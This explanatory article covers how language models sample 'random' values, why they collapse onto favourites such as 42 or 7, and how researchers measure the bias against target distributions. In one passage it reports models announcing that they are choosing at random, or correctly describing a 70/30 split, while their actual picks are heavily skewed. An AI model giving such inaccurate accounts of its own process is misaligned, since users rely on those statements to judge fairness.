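# Stated randomness and actual sampling distributions in language models

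## How a language model makes a random choice

People regularly ask large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for arbitrary choices such as a number, a coin flip or the winner of a raffle. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, a model might say that it will choose one at random, give 42, and then give 42 again in most new conversations. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent a request of this kind 200 times to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and got 42 in 78% of the calls. When they asked for a coin flip, they got heads in 85%.

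A call is one run of a model on a prompt, with no memory of other runs. A draw is the value a model gives when a prompt asks for a random choice. A favoured value is one that turns up far more often than it should, given the request, and collapse is when nearly all draws fall on one or a few values. Collapse can happen even though the system has chance built into it, because of how the system divides the work of producing a single word.

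### Tokens, logits and the sampler

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the network processes the text so far, including its own unfinished reply, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

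pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set. The resulting probabilities are the token distribution at that point in the text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on chance in AI systems, give a toy example in which a customer-service program has four possible next tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The same four logits yield quite different probabilities at different temperatures:

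| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

A higher temperature flattens the distribution, but it never changes the ranking.

The sampler, a program outside the network, then picks the token. One simple method is to lay the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "look up order" covers 0 to 0.64 and "escalate case" covers 0.64 to 0.84. If a random-number generator produces 0.70, the sampler picks "escalate case" and adds it to the text, and the network computes new logits for the next step. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens before picking. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature of 0 would mean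 dividing by zero, so at that setting most software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

The network itself is deterministic. The same text gives the same logits, provided the weights and the details of the arithmetic stay the same (on commercial services, the logits can shift slightly with the load). The network sets the probabilities, and the sampler makes the random choice. A fixed network can therefore act as a fair coin. If it gives "heads" and "tails" equal logits and everything else very low ones, the sampler will return each side half the time at any temperature above zero. Determinism therefore does not explain the 42s, although people often cite it as the reason a language model cannot be random. Jang and colleagues attribute the 42s to the probabilities the network produces.

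The sampler can make choices less even by truncating unlikely answers, but this effect was small in Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). The study, run in October 2026 on 18 lines of models with downloadable weights, computed the probability of each number directly instead of counting replies. For numbers from 1 to 30 at temperature 1, top-p truncation at 0.95 moved the distribution further from uniform by a median of only 0.035, on a scale from 0 to nearly 1, so most of the unevenness was already in the token distributions.

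Some models write a two-digit number as two tokens, so they choose it in stages. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, November 2026) examines one such model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, in which the answers 15 and 17 share the first token, 1, and differ only in the second. The probability of 17 is the probability of 1, times the probability of 7 after 1, times the probability that the model stops there. Ansari includes the last factor because replies of 17 also begin with 1, so without it the probability of answering 1 would also count those replies.

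### Two worked examples

When a model chooses between two answers at temperature T, their relative probabilities depend on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels their shared denominator and leaves p₁/p₂ = exp(gap/T), or gap = T × ln(p₁/p₂). The gap is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

If a model answers heads in 85% of calls at temperature 1, and each side of the coin is a single token, the logit gap between heads and tails is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73 nats. This preference is mild enough for temperature to change it visibly. The share of heads falls to 70% at temperature 2 and rises to 97% at temperature 0.5. No temperature brings the share to exactly 50%, because dividing 1.73 by a larger number makes it smaller but never zero.

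With a gap of 14 nats, the runner-up would appear about once in 1.2 million calls at temperature 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 16.5, the solution to 14/T = ln(0.7/0.3). Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for this split and measured a gap of 14.75 nats, which would require a temperature of a little over 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, where a 14-nat gap would still leave the runner-up with roughly one call in 1,100. A higher limit would not help much, because temperature flattens the whole vocabulary at once. At 17, a token 30 nats behind the leader keeps about a sixth of the leader's weight, and with tens of thousands of tokens that far back, most draws would be gibberish. The gap was only 6.5 nats when the prompt left out the 70/30 instruction, so asking for a mixture made the model more one-sided.

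Training produces these gaps. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant, and this usually makes the token distribution for a random pick more concentrated.

### Four things that can disagree

A conversation about a random choice involves four separate things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

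The announcement is a statement such as "I'll choose randomly". The described distribution is the set of probabilities a model writes out when asked what the distribution is. The token distribution isn't visible in an ordinary chat, but researchers with access to the logits can compute it or read it off. The empirical distribution is how often each answer appears over many calls. The standard for judging all four is the target distribution, which is the one the prompt asks for.

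Jang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given the 70/30 request, described the split almost perfectly when asked to write it out, but its token distribution put nearly all the probability on option A and all 200 draws were A. The prompt had stated the split, so repeating it was easy, but the model's answer does show that it hadn't simply lost track of the request. Models can also claim to be choosing at random when their choices are skewed. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a paper on how to test models for social bias, looked at replies in which a model forced to choose between two options claimed to be answering at random. A score near 50% would have fitted the claim, but the two models the paper abbreviates as DS-LMa-70B and DS-Qw-32B scored from 65% to 98% across five datasets.

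The token distribution generates the empirical distribution, so the two should match, and under matched conditions they do. Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B for a number from 1 to 30 and compared the computed probabilities with 5,000 sampled replies. The most likely number, 15, had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587. But both figures cover only replies that consisted of a bare number, about 15% of the total. Fixing the opening of the reply can also give a different distribution from the one the model produces after its own opening words. Huang and Liu therefore warn against reading their computed scores as the frequencies of free replies.

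### When reasoning comes first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes where the draw takes place. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experimental study of models playing a simple betting game, the models answer with a single token when reasoning is off and generate many tokens first when it is on. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary of the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked for a random digit. The words "I'll pick 7" appear partway through, and the final answer is 7. By the time the model reaches the answer, the preceding text already contains the result, so the last token is close to a copy.

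The probability of an answer over many calls is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

If a model's reasoning settles on heads in half of all calls and tails in the other half, and the model then repeats the result with a probability of 0.999, its coin is fair over many calls. The last token's probabilities would still show near certainty in each call, which could be mistaken for a heavily biased coin. For this reason, Gu and colleagues switched reasoning off before reading any logits and relied on counted answers for their main results.

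Reading the logits before the reasoning starts does not solve the problem either. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B, in its default mode, assigns a probability of 0.99965 to the marker that opens its reasoning, leaving almost no chance of a number at that position. The published figures for Qwen3 come from runs with reasoning turned off and may not apply to the default mode.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) measure when a model settles on an answer in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. They cut the model's reasoning off at several points, let it continue many times from each, and count the final answers. The model has committed once a single answer's share stays above some threshold, such as 80%, until the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used a related method on three families of reasoning models and found that they typically commit after one pivotal step.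 The probability of the final answer hardly changes after that, even if the remaining text contains a lot of hedging and rechecking. Both studies used problems with correct answers. A random pick requires less working out, so it would be surprising if models settled on one later, but neither study tested this.

### Measuring the distance from a target

The most common measure in this field is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. If the target is 50/50 and the draws come out 85/15, the distance is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap. The distance is also the share of probability that would have to move between outcomes to make the distributions match.

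The distance needs careful interpretation because it depends on the target and the sample size. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.99 against a uniform target on 1 to 100, 0.50 against a fair coin, and 0.30 against a 70/30 target if it always gives the likelier option, even though the collapse is total in each case. Small samples inflate the distance. A perfect random-number generator that produced 200 draws from 1 to 100 would show a distance of about 0.27 on average, because 200 random draws rarely cover 100 values evenly.

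Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the answers are. Normalized entropy divides this by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of options, so 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means a uniform spread. An 85/15 coin has an entropy of 0.42 nats and a normalized entropy of 0.61. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of a survey question and an invented respondent, repeating each pair 50 times. Each question had five possible answers, and the mean entropy was 0.145 nats, or 9% of the maximum. Entropy does not depend on which option is more likely, so a coin that lands heads 85% of the time has the same entropy as one that lands tails 85% of the time. Entropy therefore cannot show whether draws match an uneven target.

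A goodness-of-fit test checks whether chance alone could explain the mismatch between observed and expected results. The chi-square test, for separate categories, adds up (observed − expected)²/expected. For 170 heads and 30 tails in 200 flips, the total is 49 + 49 = 98, while a fair coin exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For continuous values, such as numbers between 0 and 1, Gu and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. A tiny p-value from either test means that a faithful sampler would almost never produce a mismatch this large, but the bias may still be small. A coin with 51% heads passes easily after 200 flips and fails badly after 100,000, so a p-value is best read alongside a measure of the distance between the distributions.

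### Three senses of "random"

None of these measures depends on the order of the outcomes. A series that alternated heads and tails forever would have a distance of zero from a fair coin, but few people would call it random. "Random" has several meanings, so "I'll choose randomly" can be true in one sense and false in another.

An outcome can be called random because chance produced it, which the philosopher Antony Eagle calls "process randomness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that a coin placed heads up shows the same face as a coin that was tossed and landed heads, but only the toss involved chance. A series of outcomes can also be called random because it has no pattern, whatever produced it. Eagle calls this "product randomness" in *Probability and Randomness* and shows that one kind can occur without the other. If someone rolls two dice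 repeatedly and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else, chance governs every roll, but the record is nearly all zeros, and anyone who always bets on 0 will nearly always win.

GPT-4o's numbers are a similar case. The sampler could have picked something other than 42 each time, yet the list of answers is highly predictable. Strictly speaking, even the sampler doesn't work by chance, because the numbers it uses usually come from an algorithm. Eagle calls such sequences pseudorandom, meaning that they have a hidden pattern no efficient test can detect. For most practical purposes, this is as good as having no pattern.

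In the remaining sense, people call a choice random when nothing about the options decided it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing choosing, which means deciding for reasons, from picking, which means taking one of several options when indifferent between them. Picking does not imply any particular probabilities. A shopper who always takes the nearest of several identical tins has no reason to prefer that tin, but anyone watching could predict which one the shopper will take.

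A user who asks for a random number from 1 to 100 usually wants every number to be equally likely. Researchers can compare a model's draws against that target distribution. Some requests don't set a target, such as the prompt Huang and Liu start with, "Give me a number between 1 and 30". It leaves out the word "random", so a model that answers 17 every time has done what the prompt asked.

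## What models pick when asked for one random value

The most direct way to study a model's random choices is to send the same prompt many times in separate calls and count the answers. Every call starts from the same prompt, so the counts estimate the distribution that the model and its sampler produce for it.

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, published some of the first results. They asked two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4 and the programming model Codex, for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and neither produced an even spread. In further tests, on Meta's LLaMA models, the output was closer to the target distribution when the model was larger or when the prompt already contained several random numbers.

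In April 2024, the data company Gramener asked three chat models for a number from 0 to 100 and published the results as *LLMs have favorites numbers*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 47 most often, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 42, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 72. Another company, LenioLabs, had found in October 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo's most common answer was 42. Either the model had changed while keeping the same name, or the two tests differed in a way that affected the answer.

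### How the favourite depends on the request

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 calls to six models: Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received 100 calls for every combination of three ranges, seven languages and six temperatures. The models usually favoured 3 for the range 1–5 and 7 for 1–10, where 7 is also the most common human answer. Popular answers for 1–100 included 37, 47 and 73. Most models avoided the ends of each range, and on 1–100 they repeatedly gave the same few numbers at every temperature.

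Models agree less as the range grows. In October 2026, Ansari compared 33 combinations of a post-trained model and a prompt format, computing probabilities instead of counting answers. For 1–5, the number 3 was the most likely in 30 combinations, and for 1–10, the number 7 was the most likely in 28. For 1–100, the number 42 ranked first most often, while 73 ranked first in six combinations, 47 in two and 37 in one. In every range larger than 1–10, no number ranked first in more than 42% of the combinations.

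Jang and colleagues tried several kinds of value on one model, GPT-4o, in a study from July 2026. They made 200 calls for each.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Different answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1–100 | 42 | 78% | 15 of 100 |
| Whole number, 1–10 | 7 | 97% | 4 of 10 |
| Letter, A–Z | G | 47% | 16 of 26 |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 2 of 2 |

A fair generator would have produced about 87 different numbers in 200 draws from 1–100. GPT-4o also avoided the extremes when asked for a decimal between 0 and 1. Its answers all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for evenly spread decimals.

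The wording of the prompt also matters. In a separate run, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fair coin as an explicit 50/50 target, and the total variation distance from that target was 0.475. This means one side came up in 97.5% of calls, compared with 85% for the plain coin flip.

Jang and colleagues then repeated three of the requests with the most common answer forbidden. GPT-4o avoided the forbidden answer in all 600 calls. With 42 forbidden, it answered 37 in 52% of calls, and with 7 forbidden, it answered 3 in 71%. The letters were spread more evenly, and with G forbidden, the most common was K, at 16%. The researchers conclude that the problem is not specific to one word or number. That seems right, although the test does not show that the model's preferences changed, because removing the most common value from an uneven distribution leaves the runner-up as the most common. In the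 original 1–10 run, only six answers were something other than 7, too few to tell whether 3 was already well ahead of the rest.

### Other models, other favourites

Jang and colleagues repeated the 1–100 request with five more models, again with 200 calls each. The last column shows how often each model gave its more common side in their separate test of a 50/50 coin.

| Model | Favourite, 1–100 | Share | Different numbers seen | Commoner side of coin |
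|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 42 | 91% | 8 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 96% |

All six models fail a test for uniformity, but to different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number 200 times. GPT-5.4 gave its most common number in only 11% of calls and used 59 different numbers. It was clearly biased, but the claim in the paper's abstract that post-trained models "collapse to a single output" is too strong for this result. A model can also do well on one request and badly on another. Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 nine times out of ten, but its coin flips were close enough to even that a fair coin would deviate at least as much about one time in eight.

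Gu and colleagues used longer runs in their April 2026 study, with 1,024 calls for each target. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro on three targets: a digit from 0 to 9, a decimal between 0 and 1, and a number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0. Every model failed every goodness-of-fit test. The highest of the twelve p-values, for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve, was about 10⁻⁴². The histograms have visible peaks, often at 7 for the digits. In a related test of the bell curve, Qwen3-14B returned values about half a standard deviation either side of the centre more often than values at the centre.

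These models reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone does not fix the problem, though it can reduce it. When Gu and colleagues switched reasoning off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time they asked for a number from 1 to 100. In Coronado-Blázquez's study, the DeepSeek-R1 model sometimes reasoned for minutes and considered as many as 40 numbers before giving one. It was among the least biased of the six models, but its answers were still far from uniform.

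Bruckner (2026) ran the widest survey of models' favourite answers, *One Token Is Enough*, to check whether companies that resell access to models supply the ones their customers pay for. He asked 165 models, in four languages, for one-word answers such as a random number between 1 and 100. The median entropy for a model, request and language was 1.0 bit, the same as an even choice between two answers. Two halves of one model's answers resembled each other about ten times more closely than the answers of different models did. He could use these patterns to assign a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

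A Chinese technology column by 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜*, reports some individual results from the survey. Over 30 calls each, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Jang and colleagues also found that 53 was Llama 3.3's most common answer, and 47 was also the most common answer from the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of GPT-4o's answers were 42, 37 or 57. The columnist also asked Claude Fable 5 once and got 73, but a single answer is almost no evidence of a distribution. These studies include no counts from models released after July 2026.

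### Requests for an uneven split

A user may want unequal chances, such as option A 70% of the time and option B 30%. Jang and colleagues gave models several such targets. The table compares the largest share in each target distribution with the share of each model's most common answer.

| Target distribution | Largest share in target | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
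| A 70%, B 30% | 70% | 100% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 and 5, 50% each; never 2, 3 or 4 | 50% | 100% | 65% | 95% | 78% |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 66% |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 40% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 61% |
| 1 to 5, 20% each | 20% | 94% | 46% | 100% | 61% |

On the second target, GPT-4o answered 1 in all 200 calls. It avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed, which any single answer can do, but it never gave 5, and producing both 1 and 5 requires varying the answer across calls. It had no trouble when asked to always output 5, which needs no variation.

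The 70/30 result could have been a default answer, because GPT-4o also answered A in all 200 calls when the prompt gave no percentages. Jang and colleagues therefore swapped the percentages to 30% for A and 70% for B, and GPT-4o answered B in all 200 calls. This shows that the instruction controlled the answer, but the model seems to have treated it as a question about which option was more likely.

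GPT-5.4 came much closer to several targets. When asked for a 70/30 split, it chose the more likely option 77% of the time, but on the three-way split it gave one answer 95% of the time instead of 50%. Jang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore do not fully hold for a newer model, even on the same prompts.

### A benchmark of equivalent choices

Numbers and coins carry associations from ordinary life. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RandomBench, a benchmark meant to cover a broader set of choices. In each of its 100 text tasks and 100 image tasks, a model has to choose at random among options meant to be equally good. The tasks include coin flips, synonymous instructions, compass directions, brands, and identical objects in a row. Zheng and colleagues tested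 seven models with reasoning switched off, using 50 calls per task at temperature 1.

Their main score is normalized entropy. Fifty fair choices among four options would score about 0.98 on average.

| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English | Images, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
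| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

GPT-5.1's score on English text is about that of a coin that lands heads 85% of the time. In three of the four columns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked one value almost every time.

Zheng and colleagues also report that models that users rated higher had lower entropy, and they suggest that stronger training in following instructions makes preferences more rigid. The evidence for this is weak because the seven models they tested came from seven companies, each with different training methods. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 spread its answers far more widely than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company.

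One RandomBench task asks for a four-digit PIN. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating the same one, but most of the other models scored between 0.87 and 0.99, which Zheng and colleagues describe as near-perfect uniformity. The published formula cannot produce scores that high. Fifty draws can contain at most 50 different PINs, so their entropy cannot exceed ln 50, and dividing that by ln 10,000 gives a maximum of about 0.42. The scores presumably use a different divisor. They suggest that these models rarely gave the same PIN twice in 50 calls, which is much weaker than uniformity, because a model that could produce only half of the 10,000 PINs would usually have few or no repeats either.

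### The order and labels of the options

Some biases follow an option's position in a list rather than its meaning. Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire" and found a preference for "up", the third option. When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the preference moved to "left" and "right", the third and fourth options.

Models also favour the third of four positions in other tasks. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question, the models tended to make C the correct answer. In one RandomBench task the four options were blank, and most of the seven models still favoured C. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the labels A to D with Greek letters, and on one task Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose γ in 86% of calls and Grok 4 Fast in 72%. They attribute this to how often γ appears in scientific writing, but γ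 also replaced C, so its position could explain the result equally well.

The same doubt applies to one of their image tasks, which shows a row of four identical roses, one with a barely visible blur on its edge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English calls and all 50 Chinese calls, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that it did so because of the blur. But the blurred rose was third in the row, so the model may have picked it for its position. Moving the blur to another rose would have separated the two explanations.

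The favourite is not always third in the list. Changing the labels changed which option Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured but did not remove the bias. With shapes as labels, it chose the square, which was second in the list, every time on one task. With meaningless strings of characters as labels, it gave the same one 84% of the time on another task.

The meaning of an option can also influence a model's choice more than the option's position does. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* found skewed choices between two people in models that claimed to be answering at random. Most of the models still tended to choose the same person when the researchers swapped the two people's order.

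### The language of the prompt

A model's most common answer can change with the language of the request. Coronado-Blázquez found the largest shifts in Gemini 2.0. At temperature 2, it answered 7 to the 1–10 request in all 100 English calls, but in 92 Hindi calls, 80 Russian, 57 French, 54 Spanish and only 34 Japanese. For 1–5, its most common answer was 1 in Japanese and 3 in most other languages. For 1–10, Llama 3.1 8B most often answered 8 in Chinese and Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 most often answered 5 in Chinese.

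In RandomBench, the side a model favored in coin flips could change with the language. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads in 32% of English calls and 74% of Chinese ones, and Grok 4 Fast gave heads in 34% of English calls and 72% of Spanish ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails nearly every time in English, Chinese and Spanish, but heads in 90% of French calls. GPT-5.1 looked heavily biased in English, with 84% heads, and nearly fair in Chinese, with 54%.

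Fifty flips are enough to establish the large reversals but not the small differences. A fair coin gives between 36% and 64% heads in about 97% of such runs, so several of the milder results could be due to chance. For the same reason, GPT-5.1's 54% does not prove that its Chinese coin is fair.

The most extreme change between languages came from Kimi K2.5, when Zheng and colleagues asked it for a whole number from −10 to 10. Its English answers had a normalized entropy of 0.73, about as much variety as choosing evenly among nine of the 21 numbers. In Chinese, it gave the same number in every call.

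### Why the favourites differ

Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour 7 and 42 because these numbers are common in training text. The number 42 has been a familiar joke since Douglas Adams made it the answer to the meaning of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Coronado-Blázquez argues that frequency alone cannot explain the preference, because 1 is the most common leading digit in most collections of numbers, so a model that simply repeated common numbers should favour 1. He proposes that models learn which numbers people give when asked for a random one.

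Human habits explain why models favour 7 better than they explain some other favourites. DeepSeek V3.2 favoured 1, as did Gemini 2.0 in Japanese. It is also unclear why human habits would lead Llama 3.3 to 53 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47, when the companies train on much of the same public text. Companies also differ in their post-training, which Jang and colleagues link to stronger concentration. Bruckner could identify model families, which fits the idea that related models inherit preferences from shared data and methods but does not show which part of the training is responsible.

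Differences between languages may have a similar explanation. Japanese or Russian text may contain different habits about numbers, and a prompt in that language may bring them out. This is a guess, because neither Coronado-Blázquez nor Zheng and colleagues compared the models' answers with their training text. The differences could also come from wording, since translating a prompt changes its wording, and GPT-4o's coin-flip result went from 85% to 97.5% with a change of wording in English alone. Separating language from wording would take several versions of the request in each language, and Coronado-Blázquez used only one.

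Coronado-Blázquez noticed that the Gemini app and the Gemini API gave different answers to the same question. The app tended to give 3 in Spanish and 4 in English. He could not determine the cause, which might be a different model version or some processing inside the app. The most frequent answer therefore depends on the whole setup, including the model version, the surrounding instructions and the settings, and a company can change any of these without announcing it.

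### What repeated calls can establish

Repeated calls can show that a bias is stable. Bruckner's matching halves are good evidence of this, and Coronado-Blázquez got similar results when he extended some of his 1–100 tests from 100 calls to 1,000. Changing only one part of the prompt can also show what affects the answers. Swapping the percentages and reordering the lists caused the answers to change, because everything else stayed the same. Explaining why the model responds that way would require changing its training or examining its internal workings.

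Even the counts depend on the calls being independent. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a study of requests for six numbers out of 49, notes that a company might store an answer and return it when the same prompt arrives again. The answers would then look concentrated even if the model would have varied them. The researchers did not check whether their own calls returned stored answers. Ansari's calculations used no sampled answers, so they rule out this effect for the models with downloadable weights, but nobody can repeat them on a commercial service that hides its probabilities.

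The lottery study also compares the models' picks with real lottery draws, which can look uneven too. For example, the number 44 did not come up once between June and August 1999. An uneven count is evidence of bias only if it is more uneven than chance would produce in a sample of that size.

These frequencies are of little use for interpreting a single conversation. A fair generator also returns 42 once in every hundred draws on average, and a biased one can return 58, so neither reply reveals whether the process was fair. The conversation may also include earlier messages or hidden instructions that were absent from the experiments, and these can change the model's probabilities.

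## Sequences of random values and the comparison with people

When a model picks one number per call, every call starts from the same text, so only the sampler can make the answers differ. When it writes many numbers in one response, each is sampled from P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), which depends on all the numbers already written. If 7 has already appeared several times, its probability can drop and other numbers become more likely. A model that answers 7 in nearly every separate call can therefore still write a long list in which all ten digits appear about equally often.

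Equal totals don't make a list random. The ten coin flips H T H H T H T T H T contain five heads and five tails, so their total variation distance from a fair coin is 0. But the outcome changes between neighbouring flips seven times out of nine (78%), while a fair coin changes half the time on average. Someone who always guessed a change would have predicted most of the flips after the first. The sequence H H H H H T T T T T has the same totals but only one change.

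Ten flips prove little, because a fair coin switches between heads and tails at least seven times in about 9% of such sequences. Switching at that rate over 1,000 flips would be practically impossible for a fair coin. Totals can also be too even. A fair coin flipped 20 times gives exactly ten heads in only 18% of cases, so a model that always produced ten heads would be failing in a way that a simple count of heads and tails would not reveal.

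### One long response or many separate calls

Zhao, Du and Wang compared the two methods in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (January 2026). They gave 11 models 15 target distributions, including a 70/30 coin, evenly spread decimals and the bell curve. For each target, they asked for 1,000 values in one response, then made 1,000 separate calls for one value each. A model passed if a goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value above 0.01, which a faithful sampler would do 99% of the time.

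| Model | Passes out of 15, one response | Passes out of 15, separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 (40%) | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 (20%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 (13%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 (13%) | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 (13%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

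In total, there were 18 passes out of 165 for single responses and one for separate calls, by Llama 4 Scout on the 70/30 coin. On the same coin, seven other models missed the target by about as much as a model that always gave the more likely side. GPT-4o did best in single responses, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2.

Zhao and colleagues also measured each mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values would have to move, on average, to match the target distribution. For decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.009 in one response and 0.15 over separate calls. Not every model did much better in a single response. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.15 in one response and 0.17 over separate calls.

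Temperature mattered more for values generated in a single response than it usually does for values drawn separately. GPT-4o passed six tests at temperature 1 but none at 0.2 or 0.5. At 1.2 it passed four, and on three other targets it produced text that the researchers could not read as numbers.

Longer lists didn't bring the values closer to the target distribution. Zhao and colleagues varied the length from 50 to 2,000 values for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and in single responses the distance from the target rose steadily beyond about 1,000 values. They also report a slower rise across separate calls, which is hard to explain because identical calls should all draw from one fixed distribution. By the paper's own equations, the distance should settle as the sample grows. They suggest that larger samples expose more of the mismatch, which would explain falling p-values but not a growing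 distance.

These tests ignore order and assume that the values are independent. A model that keeps its counts balanced can pass more easily than a real random-number generator, so even GPT-4o's six passes don't show that its lists were random.

### Patterns in the order

An April 2026 study by Gu and colleagues examined the order of values in a sequence. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on digits from 0 to 9, using three methods that let the model see earlier values.

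In the first, each new call included the full list of previous draws. The totals came out close to even, but the model tended to avoid digits it had given in about the last ten draws. The effect was strong in one published list, where the first ten draws (4, 8, 2, 6, 3, 5, 9, 1, 0, 7) used every digit once, and so did the next ten. A fair ten-sided die does this in about one of every 2,750 sets of ten rolls. After 60 draws, the digit 5 had appeared seven times, 4 had appeared five times, and the other eight digits had appeared six times each. A fair die would produce totals this even in fewer than one of every 50,000 sets of 60 rolls. Gu and colleagues then asked for another draw. According to the model's summarized reasoning, the earlier values were irrelevant, but its answer was 4, the least used digit. A single answer like this could be a coincidence, but it fits the overall pattern.

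The second method gave the model only its last draw. The totals became heavily biased, and the model mostly alternated between the low digits 1 and 2 and the high digit 7. Given only one earlier value, the model could move away from it but couldn't balance the counts.

The third method was to request 1,024 digits in one response. The digits again appeared fairly equally often, but some responses started repeating a fixed sequence. One was irregular for the first 40 digits and then repeated 4, 9, 0, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5 until it ended. Each digit makes up exactly a tenth of this sequence, but anyone who notices the repetition can predict every later value. Gemini 2.5 Pro also miscounted, and some responses contained more than 10,000 numbers.

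The first value in a list has no earlier values to offset, so it should show the same bias as a single draw. Gu and colleagues ran the third method many times and found that the first and second digits did not follow the target distribution. Lists of numbers meant to follow a bell curve always started within a very small range. None of the three methods reproduced the bell curve well, and Qwen3-32B did poorly even with digits when it was given its full history.

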